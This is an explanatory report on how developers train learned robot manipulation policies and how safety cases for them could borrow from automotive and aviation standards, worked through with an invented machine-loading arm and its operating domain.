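# Safety assurance of learned robot manipulation policies, compared with automotive and aviation practice

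## What learned manipulation policies and safety cases are

Robot manipulation is the handling of objects by robot arms and hands, such as picking, packing, folding and assembling. For decades engineers programmed industrial arms one motion at a time, and the arms repeated those motions behind fences. A growing number of arms and humanoids now run a *learned policy* instead, a neural network that turns camera images, joint readings and often an instruction ("fold the towel") into motion commands. Developers train most of these policies by *imitation learning*, in which the network learns to reproduce actions recorded in human demonstrations.

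Safety assurance means showing, by argument and evidence, that a machine is acceptably safe for a stated use. Car and aircraft makers have done this for a long time, often starting from written requirements that engineers can trace to particular parts of the design. A learned manipulation policy has no parts that correspond to such requirements. Nobody writes down what the robot should do when, for example, a sleeve covers the gripper, and its behaviour then depends on millions or billions of numerical weights that no engineer can check one by one.

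### How developers train and run a policy

An operator steers the robot through a task many times, usually by remote control, while a computer records the sensor readings and the robot's actions at each time step. For a narrow task, the data set can be small. In *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025), a benchmark for manipulation around hazards, each policy learned one task from 100 simulated demonstrations. A motion planner, not a human, generated the demonstrations, with the objects in new positions each time.

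The simplest training method, *behaviour cloning*, trains the network to predict the demonstrator's action from each recorded observation. If xₜ is the observation at step t, uₜ the demonstrator's action and π(xₜ) the network's action, training adjusts the weights to minimise the sum of ‖π(xₜ) − uₜ‖² over the recorded steps. This sum has no term for force, breakage or injury, so the policy learns to keep clear of a bystander's hand only if hands appear in the data, and only as far as the demonstrators did.

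Squared error also favours the average of the demonstrated actions, which can be a bad action. If half the demonstrators pass to the left of a bottle and half to the right, the average path goes through the bottle. Diffusion and flow-matching policies avoid this by learning a distribution of actions. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and removes noise over several passes until a plausible motion remains. A flow-matching policy learns a velocity field that carries random numbers towards such a motion. However, Agia (2026) points out in the Stanford dissertation *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that the sampled actions can differ greatly from one time step to the next, which makes a failing policy harder to recognise.

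A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) adds general knowledge to this method. Developers take a network already trained on images and text and train it further on robot data until it outputs actions, so that one policy can cover many tasks and accept instructions in words. According to Agia, VLAs are the most capable manipulation policies today but are still much less reliable than humans. A change in lighting, in an object's shape or position, or in the wording of the instruction can make one fail, sometimes in ways its designers could not have foreseen.

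Most current policies predict an *action chunk*, which is a short sequence of future actions. The policy outputs h actions, the robot carries out the first k, and then the policy runs again on new sensor readings. Until it runs again, changes in the camera image don't affect the planned motion. For example, if the robot carries out ten actions a second and k = 8, a hand that enters the workspace just after an observation has no effect on the policy's output for 0.8 seconds.

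The learned policy rarely drives the motors directly. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) describes a common arrangement in which the policy outputs desired gripper positions and a conventional controller, running at a much higher rate, moves the arm towards them. Even a robot that its makers call end-to-end therefore often has a conventional controller beneath the learned policy.

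### How small errors compound

Demonstrations cover only the states that the demonstrators reached. When the learned policy controls the robot, each small error puts the robot in a slightly different state, and the next action starts from there. As these errors accumulate, the network may soon receive images unlike any in its training data.

Suppose an arm carries a full cup along a straight path, and every command is off by 0.1 mm. Let dₜ be the distance from the demonstrated path after t steps, with dₜ₊₁ = a·dₜ + 0.1 mm, where a depends on how the policy responds to being off the path. If each command removes a tenth of the existing offset (a = 0.9), the cup never strays more than 1 mm. If the commands take no account of the offset (a = 1), the cup is 5 mm off the path after 50 steps. If the unfamiliar images off the path lead the policy to increase the offset by a tenth with each command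 (a = 1.1), the cup is 1.6 mm off after 10 steps, which would be hard to notice, and 116 mm off after 50. The error measured on the demonstration data could be the same in all three cases, because the demonstrations never left the path.

Researchers call this *compounding error*. For tasks with a finite set of states and actions, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that the error can grow with the square of the task's length, because the learner cannot recover after a mistake, and that no algorithm avoids this without extra assumptions. Robot motion is continuous, and error can grow even faster in that setting. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed systems in which disturbances die out by themselves and the expert is smooth and predictable. They proved that any smooth, deterministic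 imitator still does worse in execution than on the demonstration data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. When they simulated one such system, sending no commands at all matched the expert more closely than every learned policy they tried.

These are worst-case constructions, and Simchowitz and his co-authors also prove that sufficiently varied demonstrations remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues analysed two common remedies. One is to add noise to the expert's actions during recording, so that the data include small departures from the path and the corrections that follow. The other is action chunking, which provably helps when the underlying system is stable on its own, as an arm following position commands is. However, the arm's controller does not stabilise a glass that is sliding out of the gripper. Chunking also has a safety drawback, because longer chunks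 make the robot move for longer without responding to what has just come into view.

### A failed task and a harmed person

Robot-learning research mostly scores a *rollout*, one complete attempt at a task, by whether the robot finished the task. *Task failure* means that it did not, whether or not anyone was in danger. A robot can also cause harm while completing its task. For example, an arm could put a kitchen knife into a drawer but cut someone working at the same counter along the way.

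| | Nobody is hurt | Somebody is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| **Task failure** | The arm stops above the counter and never grasps the knife. | The knife slips from the gripper and lands on the person's foot. |
| **Task success** | The arm puts the knife away and keeps clear of the person throughout. | The knife ends up in the drawer after the blade has crossed the person's forearm. |

A success rate counts every rollout that completes the task, whether or not it was safe. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) gives an example from the household benchmark B1K, where a robot that drops the knife on the floor while slicing vegetables loses no points. *SafeStage* (2026) calls such rollouts "unsafe success". *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) aims for a high probability that a rollout is both successful and safe.

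In simulation, policies can complete a task and still break safety rules. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) re-scored existing benchmark tasks against eight families of safety rules, including a 200-newton limit on contact force and a 15-degree limit on tilting a held object. On tabletop tasks, fifteen policies had success rates above 90 percent, but 18 to 28 percent of their rollouts broke a rule. On kitchen tasks, 38 to 56 percent of the *successful* rollouts broke a rule, depending on the policy.

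These percentages are not injury rates. The simulated scenes contain no people, and Fan and colleagues describe their thresholds as stand-ins. One rule forbids moving a neighbouring object by more than 5 mm, so a rollout can count as unsafe because the robot nudged a salt shaker. The results also depend a good deal on the choice of tasks and rules. In *MANIGUARD* (2026), which has its own tasks and rules, 6 to 21 percent of successful rollouts included a violation. In both benchmarks, policies often finish tasks in ways that break the benchmark's safety rules.

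Task failure is still a useful warning sign. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) counted violations per safety-relevant event, such as a grasp or a release, so that a policy gains no advantage by attempting little. Failed rollouts were 1.7 to 7 times as risky per event as successful ones. It is less clear whether better policies are safer. The more successful policies broke fewer rules per event on tabletop tasks. They tended to break more on the more complex kitchen tasks, but with only five policies this correlation was not statistically significant. Another reason to report the success rate beside a safety score is that a policy that never moves looks perfectly safe, as *MANIGUARD* shows.

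Some papers add to the confusion by defining safety in terms of task performance. *To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) observes that imitation learning has no universal definition of safety and proposes one that guarantees maximum task success from states within a certain region. *TAIL-Safe* (2026) treats basic safety as assurance that the robot will perform the task as demonstrated. Both guarantees concern the rows of the table above. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) makes a more useful distinction. It counts robustness to noise or unfamiliar scenes as safety evidence only when that robustness is tied to a hazard, such as a collision or excessive force.

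### Hazard, risk and the safety case

A *hazard* is a condition of the robot and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as a moving arm with a knife in its gripper and a person within reach. *Risk* combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A blunt gripper moving slowly in the same place poses less risk because a blow from it would do less damage. A *safety function* is a function whose failure can immediately raise the risk of harm, such as a protective stop that halts the arm when someone comes too close.

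A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Standards and notations for writing one differ between industries, but the core pattern fits in three lines. For an arm at a packing station, with invented numbers, it might run:

- **Claim:** The moving arm will not strike a person who walks up to the station.
- **Argument:** A scanner detects anyone within 1.5 m of the arm's reach, and a safety controller separate from the learned policy stops the arm before that person can get to it.
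- **Evidence:** In the worst measured case the arm comes to rest 0.5 seconds after detection, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m in that time.

This argument does not depend on the policy's success rate. The claim would hold even if the arm dropped every parcel, and flawless packing would not strengthen it. A hazard that the scanner does not prevent, such as the gripper flinging a parcel, needs a separate claim.

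*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) recommends organising the whole safety case hazard by hazard and recording which hazards have a barrier that works without the learned policy, such as a safety-rated stop, a mechanical limit, or an independently enforced cap on speed or force. Other hazards may have no such barrier. For example, an arm that hands tools to a person has to come close to them, so part of the safety argument depends on how the policy behaves. Changing the policy can invalidate the evidence for those hazards.

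### Where such robots work now

The clearest public accounts of arms running a VLA in paid work come from two customers of Physical Intelligence, which develops such models. Physical Intelligence (2026) published both accounts on 24 February in *The Physical Intelligence Layer*. Weave Robotics folds laundry with its robots at a laundromat in San Francisco. Ultra packs online orders in American warehouses, and one of its robots worked a full shift at 96.4 percent autonomy. Both companies use their own robot hardware and run π0.6, a VLA that they adapted through imitation, using supervised fine-tuning. Remote staff step in when the model gets stuck. A sister model, π*0.6, also learned from human corrections and its own experience, according to The Robot Report. Weave and Ultra measure autonomy, success, missed grasps, interventions and throughput, but give neither total operating hours nor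 any count of unwanted contacts with people.

Humanoid maker Figure reports in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* that its Figure 02 robot ran for more than 1,250 hours over 11 months at BMW's Spartanburg plant and loaded over 90,000 sheet-metal parts. heise online's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* lists the targets as placement accuracy above 99 percent per shift and no human interventions, both of which measure task performance. The successor, Figure 03, has since started sorting parts into assembly order at the same plant. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* attributes the new robot's whole-body control to Helix 02, the company's learned controller. Figure 02 logged the 1,250 hours, so they do not count as experience with Helix 02.

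Digit, a two-legged humanoid from Agility Robotics in Oregon, has the largest total of logged hours. It is known mainly for stacking plastic bins. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg story of 16 September, reports that Agility operates in nine customer facilities and has logged more than 65,000 hours. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* identifies one learned part, a model that coordinates the robot's whole body. Agility developed it with NVIDIA's simulation software. This model is a different component from a policy that copies human demonstrations of a task, so Digit's hours are only indirect evidence about imitation-learned manipulation.

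The 65,000 hours are even weaker evidence about safety around people, because they come from earlier Digits, which had to work behind physical barriers as their main safeguard. A Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint describes one such barrier, a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory. Agility designed Digit 5, which it unveiled on 15 September 2026, to work near people without a barrier. It uses sensors and AI algorithms to detect someone nearby, then stops or sits down if necessary.

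## How a safety argument is structured for cars, aircraft and robot arms

The three-line argument for the packing station holds for a person who walks. But someone running at 4 m/s covers 2 m in the half second the arm takes to stop. This is more than the scanner's 1.5 m range, so the runner reaches the arm while it is still moving. The argument therefore depends on the unstated assumption that nobody runs, which a reader can easily miss.

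### Goal Structuring Notation

Safety engineers draw diagrams to bring such assumptions into view. One of the two most common notations is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly developed at the University of York in the 1990s. Its current definition is the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A GSN diagram is a tree of boxes with the main claim at the top. Arrows lead down from each claim to whatever supports it, and sideways to the conditions under which it applies. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, list six kinds of box. Here they are for the packing station, again with invented details:

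| Element | What it records | Packing station |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim to establish | The moving arm will not strike a person who walks up to the station. |
| Strategy | How the goal breaks down into smaller goals | Show that the scanner detects the person, then that the arm stops in time. |
| Solution | Evidence for a goal | A log of 200 measured stops, the slowest taking 0.5 seconds |
| Context | How to read a goal or strategy | This arm, this scanner, parcels up to 5 kg |
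| Assumption | Something taken as true | Nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s. |
| Justification | Why a choice is acceptable | The aisle is too short for a person to break into a run. |

The diagram now includes the running person. An assessor who doubts the assumption can work out that the argument fails above 3 m/s, then measure the aisle.

Many branches of a safety case look alike, so engineers can write one branch with blanks and fill it in from a table. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) gives an aircraft example in which the same branch covers brake-control software, where the hazard is a runway overrun, and fuel-control software, where the hazard is an engine starved of fuel. A robot maker with fifty customer sites could save a lot of work this way, but could also copy a justification written for a short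 aisle to a warehouse with a long one.

A tidy diagram can still contain a bad argument. The club itself stresses that GSN needs a process of review and challenge around it.

### What the three automotive standards cover

*ISO 26262* covers harm from malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed sensor that makes the brakes engage on a motorway. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where that harm could occur, and how well the people involved could avoid it. These ratings set an integrity level from A to D. An event gets level D, which calls for the most rigorous development, if it could be fatal, can happen in everyday situations, and is very hard for drivers to control.

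A learned policy can endanger someone without any malfunction. For example, a gripper might close on a worker's hand because the worker's grey glove looks much like the grey castings in the training data. This can happen even when the camera and computer work correctly and the network's weights are unchanged since training.

*ISO 21448* covers hazards of this kind under the term "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It treats such an event as a causal chain in which a triggering condition (the grey glove) combines with a shortcoming of the system (the policy confuses gloves with castings) to produce hazardous behaviour. Harm follows if a person is exposed to that behaviour and nobody brings it under control in time. Engineers can break the chain at any link, for example by issuing orange gloves. They also have to search for unknown triggering conditions, which is the hardest part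 for a policy that learned from images.

The hazards covered by the two standards overlap. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023), which describes how the American robotaxi company Waymo argues for the safety of its cars, points out that an electronic malfunction can also lead to hazardous driving behaviour. The same overlap exists for a robot arm. A cracked camera lens, which is a fault, and glare from a window, which is not, can both blur the image and lead the policy to make the same wrong movement.

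UL describes *UL 4600* as requiring a claim-based safety case for the whole "item", meaning the vehicle plus everything else that contributes to its safety. The standard lists topics to address and requires some specific documents, such as a hazard log. Assessors check that the case is reasonably complete and well formed. According to the scope text in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, the requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" to ensure this, so a company can conform and still overlook a hazard that the standard doesn't mention.

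A robot maker could in principle use *UL 4600* too, because the third edition covers autonomous vehicles "and other products that operate without human supervision", according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). In practice it remains mostly a vehicle standard. The testing company UL Solutions offers *UL 4600* safety cases to automotive customers. In *Applying Automotive AI Safety Lessons to Robotics and Automation*, it instead offers robot makers a different AI product standard, *UL 3115*, and checks on conventional safety electronics.

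### Waymo's published approach

The top claim of Waymo's safety case is the "absence of unreasonable risk" from its driverless taxi service. *ISO 26262* defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a certain context according to society's moral concepts. The claim therefore allows for some crashes, and Waymo has to specify how many there can be and how severe they can be.

Favarò and her co-authors divide the hazards into three categories. Architectural hazards come from how the platform is built, such as a blind spot between two sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from everything around the driving, such as badly secured cargo or a stranger getting into the car. All three have equivalents in a robot cell, where a large part can block the wrist camera, the arm can swing past someone's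 head, and a cleaner can move the tray.

Waymo uses the categories mainly to organise work between teams. They overlap, and one hazard can call for several kinds of measures. For example, Waymo could address poor visibility by fitting the sensors with a cleaning system and also having the car slow down where something blocks its view.

Before each new release, Waymo reviews twelve criteria, which Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out in full:

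| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Causes of each hazard, and mitigations for those above a risk target |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement passes its tests, and the risk from those that do not |
| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference driver |
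| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slow driving |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic rules |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Performance in scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
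| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each reported bug |
| Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low", tracked until someone resolves them |
| Field safety | New risks that appear in service, with the option of suspending it |

Several of these criteria measure whether people have done their safety work and do not directly measure how the car drives. Risk management, for example, tracks open issues and how long staff take to close them.

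Each criterion forms a branch of the safety case, which Waymo writes as tables of claims in ordinary language. Waymo has to justify each criterion as well as report the result. For collision avoidance testing, it has to show that the reference driver is a reasonable standard, that the scenarios cover enough of what happens on the road, and that the test results are sound. Robot benchmarks rarely include this kind of justification. The 200-newton contact limit in *SafeVLA-Bench* is easy to check in simulation, but a safety case would also need a justification for allowing 200 newtons on a worker's hand or face.

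Waymo has published its method but not the safety case itself or the pass marks for the twelve criteria. Outsiders can therefore judge whether the criteria are sensible, but not how well a given release met them. Senior staff weigh the twelve results together without a formula. No criterion formally outranks the others, but a single event has been enough to block a deployment. Staff can also approve a release with limits, for example on where the cars drive and how many miles they cover.

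### Aviation's prescribed objectives

Airliner manufacturers show that they have met objectives that industry and regulators agreed beforehand. They mostly don't write a top-level claim and argue down from it. Three documents cover most of this work. *ARP4754B* describes how to develop aircraft systems from requirements, *ARP4761A* describes how to analyse their failures, and *DO-178C* sets objectives for software.

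The process starts with severity. For each function of the aircraft, engineers ask what would happen if it failed or did the wrong thing, and place the result in one of five classes. A failure that would probably destroy the aircraft is catastrophic, and for large airliners its probability has to be extremely low, on the order of one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody can demonstrate such a figure for software by testing it, so the severity class instead sets how rigorously engineers must develop the software:

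| Worst effect of a failure | Software level | Objectives in *DO-178C* |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | B | 69 |
| Major | C | 62 |
| Minor | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | E | 0 |

At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if the software allows full braking only when the aircraft's weight is on its wheels and the wheels are spinning, the tests must show that changing either condition alone can prevent full braking. Every piece of code must also trace back to a requirement.

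These objectives provide little assurance for a learned policy. A neural network runs as a long series of multiplications and additions, with hardly any decisions in the code. A handful of camera images could exercise every line, and an untrained network would score as well on coverage as a trained one. An arm maker could therefore meet the testing objectives and learn almost nothing about what the arm will do. Tracing fails as well, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement such as "do not close on a hand".

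Aviation has a safety argument too, but most of it was settled when the standards were written. Committees decided that software developed to those standards deserves a certain amount of trust, and each applicant relies on that decision. Applicants therefore have less freedom to pick favourable evidence. This approach works well as long as the new design resembles what the committees had in mind. Explicit safety cases are more common in other parts of aviation, mainly air traffic management, military aircraft and some drone operations. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* recommends argument diagrams because written descriptions are "often incomplete, unclear or contain implicit assumptions".

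### The Nimrod and the problem of bias

The best-known failure of a safety case also comes from British military aviation. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) examined how the aircraft's safety case came about. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ in an independent role.

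The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and writing the case became a paperwork exercise. He concluded that with proper care they would have found the fire risk and the aircraft would not have been lost, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

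A robot company can make the same assumption. After thousands of hours without an injury, its staff may well believe the arm is safe and treat the safety case as a formality, even if a fence kept people away from the arm for most of those hours.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects more generally that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to gather facts in its favour, often after the design is finished. An engineer looking for ways the system could hurt someone might find quite different facts. On this view, the problem begins with the top claim, because people who start from "the arm is acceptably safe" already know which conclusion they are meant to reach. Favarò and colleagues discuss this objection in their account of Waymo's approach.

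Supporters of safety cases reply that a case should include the arguments against it. The 2021 version of GSN has symbols for this, which the Safety-Critical Systems Club links directly to Haddon-Cave's criticism. A reviewer can attach a challenge to any claim, piece of evidence or connecting arrow, and a cross marks any element that a challenge defeats. An answer to a challenge is recorded as a challenge to that challenge, and both stay in the diagram. For the packing station, a reviewer might object that the scanner's beam passes over a person who kneels to pick up a parcel. The case's writers would then have to test with a kneeling person or lower the scanner.

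*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents another approach in its trial safety case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The case has separate entries for "warrants", which state what each step of the argument depends on, and "defeaters", which record what could undo a claim. These entries prompt authors to look for weak points as they write, but they still rely on someone wanting to find them.

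It therefore matters whether a safety case is reviewed independently. At Waymo, a team that did not develop the safety methods writes the case, the owners of those methods check it for accuracy, and a third reviewer looks for bias, as Favarò and colleagues describe. All of them work for Waymo. *UL 4600* also allows the independent assessor to be an employee of the company, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The Nimrod's safety case had an outside company in an independent role and still missed the fire risk, so formal independence proves little. A record of the challenges the reviewers raised and what the engineers changed as a result would be more convincing.

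Haddon-Cave (2017) still supported safety cases, and told Britain's nuclear industry that building one can be "either dull and tedious or enjoyable and rewarding", depending on attitude.

### Published arguments for robots

Robot makers have few published safety cases to copy. The most complete is in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023), which presents a safety case for a hypothetical robot that surveys a storage pond for spent nuclear fuel. The case focuses on one hazard, a collision with the pond or its contents, and offers two ways to control it.

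The simpler design surrounds the robot with thin feelers. When one touches something, it trips a switch that cuts power to the propellers. This guard works regardless of what the navigation software does, and Anderson and Dennis are reasonably certain that an operator could use it today. The second design lets the robot steer around obstacles using hand-written rules that a computer can check exhaustively. A conventional distance sensor backs up the learned image classifier, because Anderson and Dennis do not consider it feasible to place a safety claim on machine learning. The tools for this design were not mature enough when they wrote the case.

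Much of this case is a placeholder because the robot does not exist, so there are no test records or design documents to cite. The guard's task is also simpler than it would be on an arm. A pond robot that loses power to its propellers floats where it is, whereas an arm that loses power may drop what it is holding. Anderson and Dennis note that if the control software relies on the guard too often, the guard wears out, and operators may start to ignore it or switch it off. This applies directly to arms, so even a case that rests on an independent stop needs some evidence about how often the learned policy will trigger it.

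*Collaborative AI Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks* (Adigun, Camilli and colleagues, 2021) describes a case closer to manipulation, in which an arm sorts objects on a conveyor belt next to a person and learns from that person's gestures how to classify them. The team models the risks, derives claims such as "the risk of insufficient distance is acceptable in this situation", and then searches a simulator for conditions that violate them. In one run, raising the belt speed from 0.1 to 0.5 m/s brought the arm and the person too close together. Adigun and colleagues say that nobody has settled how much testing is adequate for a machine-learning component, so the argument lacks a standard of proof and "acceptable" has no agreed meaning yet.

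Yan and colleagues fill in the lowest level of the argument. Their case studies include a screw-removing robot that adapts to new types of screw. Engineers write a requirement in restricted English, software turns it into a mathematical statement, and a checking tool tests the statement against a model of the robot's control software. The result goes directly into the safety case as evidence, and the tools can repeat most of the process when the software changes. However, the method starts from a partly completed argument that someone else has supplied. It also needs a model with defined states and transitions, which is available for an ordinary stop controller but not for a learned policy.

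Two other publications describe cells much like a machine-loading station. *YAP* (2020) presents a tool for deriving safety controllers from a hazard analysis. Its example is an arm that carries work pieces between an operator's bench and a welder, with a safety controller that can stop the cell, for instance when the operator gets close to the weld spot. The arm repeats a fixed cycle, so the example does not show how to argue that learned motions are safe. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) uses learned policies to handle motors, insert cables and solder on a production task. It replays recordings of ten motors being produced with workers present, to see how much downtime different safety zones would cause. It leaves full safety certification out of scope.

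None of these publications contains a complete safety argument for an imitation-learned arm working beside a person. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014) already called for new approaches to assuring factory robots that learn from demonstration. Ten years later, the organisers of the workshop behind *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) were still asking regulators what evidence they would expect in a robot's safety case.

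### A loading arm beside a worker

The example here is an imaginary work cell, and all its numbers are made up. A robot arm loads metal parts into a cutting machine, a task it learned from demonstrations. A worker stands beside it, refills the tray of raw parts and takes away the finished ones.

The top claim is that the cell is acceptably safe for this worker while the arm loads the listed parts into the machine. The context is a set of parts weighing up to 2 kg, one model of machine, and the layout and lighting at installation. The strategy is to address each hazard in turn, which assumes that the list of hazards is complete. The list here covers five hazards during loading and omits others, such as electric shock and injuries during maintenance, that a real case would have to include.

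| Hazard | Claim | Argument | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm strikes worker | The moving arm does not hit the worker. | A scanner detects the worker, and a controller separate from the policy stops the arm in time. | Stopping distance at full speed and load; detection of a person who kneels or leans in |
| Hand caught in gripper | The gripper cannot injure a hand. | The gripper's drive cannot exceed a force that a hand can bear. | Force measured at the jaws, including their edges |
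| Part dropped on worker | A dropped part lands away from the worker. | The separate controller keeps the gripper above a table with a raised rim, and the worker stands outside it. | Drop tests at full height and speed, with parts that bounce and roll |
| Badly seated part thrown out when the machine starts | The machine cannot start on a badly seated part. | Sensors in the clamp check the part's position, and an interlock blocks the start until they confirm it and the door is shut. | Trials with parts misplaced on purpose; proof that the door withstands a thrown part |
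| Sharp part swung at face height | No sharp edge passes through the space where the worker's face can be. | The separate controller limits the gripper's height, and the policy holds the part so that it does not stick up above that limit. | Head positions of workers at the station; measurements of how the policy holds each part |

This is an outline of a safety case, with the right-hand column still to be filled in. The RobotCorp safety case is similarly incomplete. It was written for a decision on further funding and argues only that a full case would be possible once the controls and evidence exist.

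The branches also affect one another. To protect a hand, the gripper should squeeze gently, but a gentle grip makes it more likely that a part will fall. A gripper with two flat jaws holds a part by friction and needs a force of at least

F = m(g + a) / 2μ

on each jaw, where m is the part's mass, g is gravity, a is the arm's upward acceleration and μ is the friction between jaw and metal. With a 2 kg part, μ = 0.2 and normal movements of up to 5 m/s², the gripper needs 74 newtons. A force limit of 90 newtons looks comfortable. Now suppose the worker steps in while the arm is moving down, and the arm brakes at 10 m/s². The gripper needs 99 newtons and the part slips out. The stop that keeps the arm from striking the worker has caused it to drop a part, just when the worker is close. Someone who reviews each branch separately would probably miss this, so the case also needs a claim that the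 safety measures do not defeat one another.

A badly seated part is a task failure while the machine is off, but it becomes a hazard when the cutter starts, because the cutter can throw it. If the clamp sensors and interlock work, they keep the machine from starting, so a policy that seats one part in ten badly only wastes time. If the machine instead starts when the policy signals that it has finished, that signal is part of a safety function, and the safety case has to show how often the signal is wrong. The interlock's logic is also simple enough to check with the kind of tool that Yan and colleagues use.

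The sharp part is the hardest of the five. Slowing the arm helps less than in a blunt collision, because a thin edge can cut with little force. The height limit applies to the gripper, but the danger is at the far end of the part. Suppose a part can stick out 0.3 m from the gripper, and the worker's face comes down to 1.1 m when they bend over the tray. Keeping the gripper below 0.8 m would protect the face however the policy holds the part, but the arm could not load the machine if its clamp is 1.0 m above the floor. The designers can lower the machine, put a screen in front of the worker or smooth the edges of the parts before they reach the tray. If they do none of these, this branch depends on the policy picking up every part the right way round.

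## Defining the operating conditions and checking the training data

The loading arm's safety case covers parts weighing up to 2 kg, but the arm can drop a 2 kg part when it brakes hard. One remedy is to restrict the arm to lighter parts. This limit belongs in the *operational design domain* (ODD), the set of conditions under which a system should work. The ODD narrows what the safety case has to prove and, for a learned policy, also determines what the training data should contain.

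### Writing an ODD for a car

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), usually cited as *ISO 34503*, gives developers of self-driving cars a hierarchy of conditions to work through. It includes static conditions, such as road layout and signs, and dynamic ones, such as weather, light and other traffic. Each branch divides further. Under "drivable area", for example, ISO lists type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface.

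The developer then states what each branch allows. A robotaxi company might permit city streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h, in daylight or under street lights, and exclude snow-covered roads. People and software can both read the finished definition, so test engineers can generate scenarios from it.

The standard has a separate term, *target operational domain*, for the actual conditions where the car will operate. If the city gets snow in January and the ODD excludes snow, the company needs a plan for when it snows.

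A UN forum adopted the first global rules on driverless vehicles in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). ODDs are among the topics in the *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, which GRVA, the UN's working party on automated vehicles, is preparing to explain those rules.

### An ODD for the loading arm

In its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes operating conditions at two levels. Engineers first describe the operational domain of the whole system, then the operational design domain (ODD) of the machine-learning component. The ODD can be narrower than the system's domain if the component performs well enough in only part of it. The ODD also includes conditions that matter mainly to the component, such as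 camera blur from vibration. The range of one parameter can depend on the value of another.

The loading arm needs such a dependency. Rearranging the earlier friction formula gives the heaviest part that the gripper can hold:

m = 2μF / (g + a)

With the gripper at its 90-newton limit and the arm braking at 10 m/s², a dry part (μ = 0.2) can weigh up to 1.8 kg. If cutting oil halves the friction, the limit drops to 0.9 kg. An ODD for the arm might then look like this, again with invented values:

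| Condition | Inside the ODD | How staff can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Eight listed steel parts, in a single layer in the tray | Part numbers on the delivery |
| Mass and friction | Up to 1.8 kg if dry, up to 0.9 kg if oily | Scales; a dry part must not slide on the jaw material at a tilt of 12 degrees, or an oily one at 6 degrees |
| Lighting | 300 to 1,000 lux at the tray, no direct sun | Light meter, at several times of day |
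| Camera position | Within 2 mm and 0.5 degrees of where it was during recording | Printed target on the bench |
| Fixture | One clamp model, open and free of metal chips | Inspection at the start of each shift |
| People | One trained worker beside the tray, wearing orange gloves | Staffing plan and glove supply |
| Instructions | "Load", plus one of eight part numbers | Fixed buttons, no free text |

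The row about people is the easiest to misuse, because declaring visitors out of scope in the safety case does not protect them. Visitors will sometimes walk up to the machine even if the ODD excludes them, so the scanner still has to stop the arm for them.

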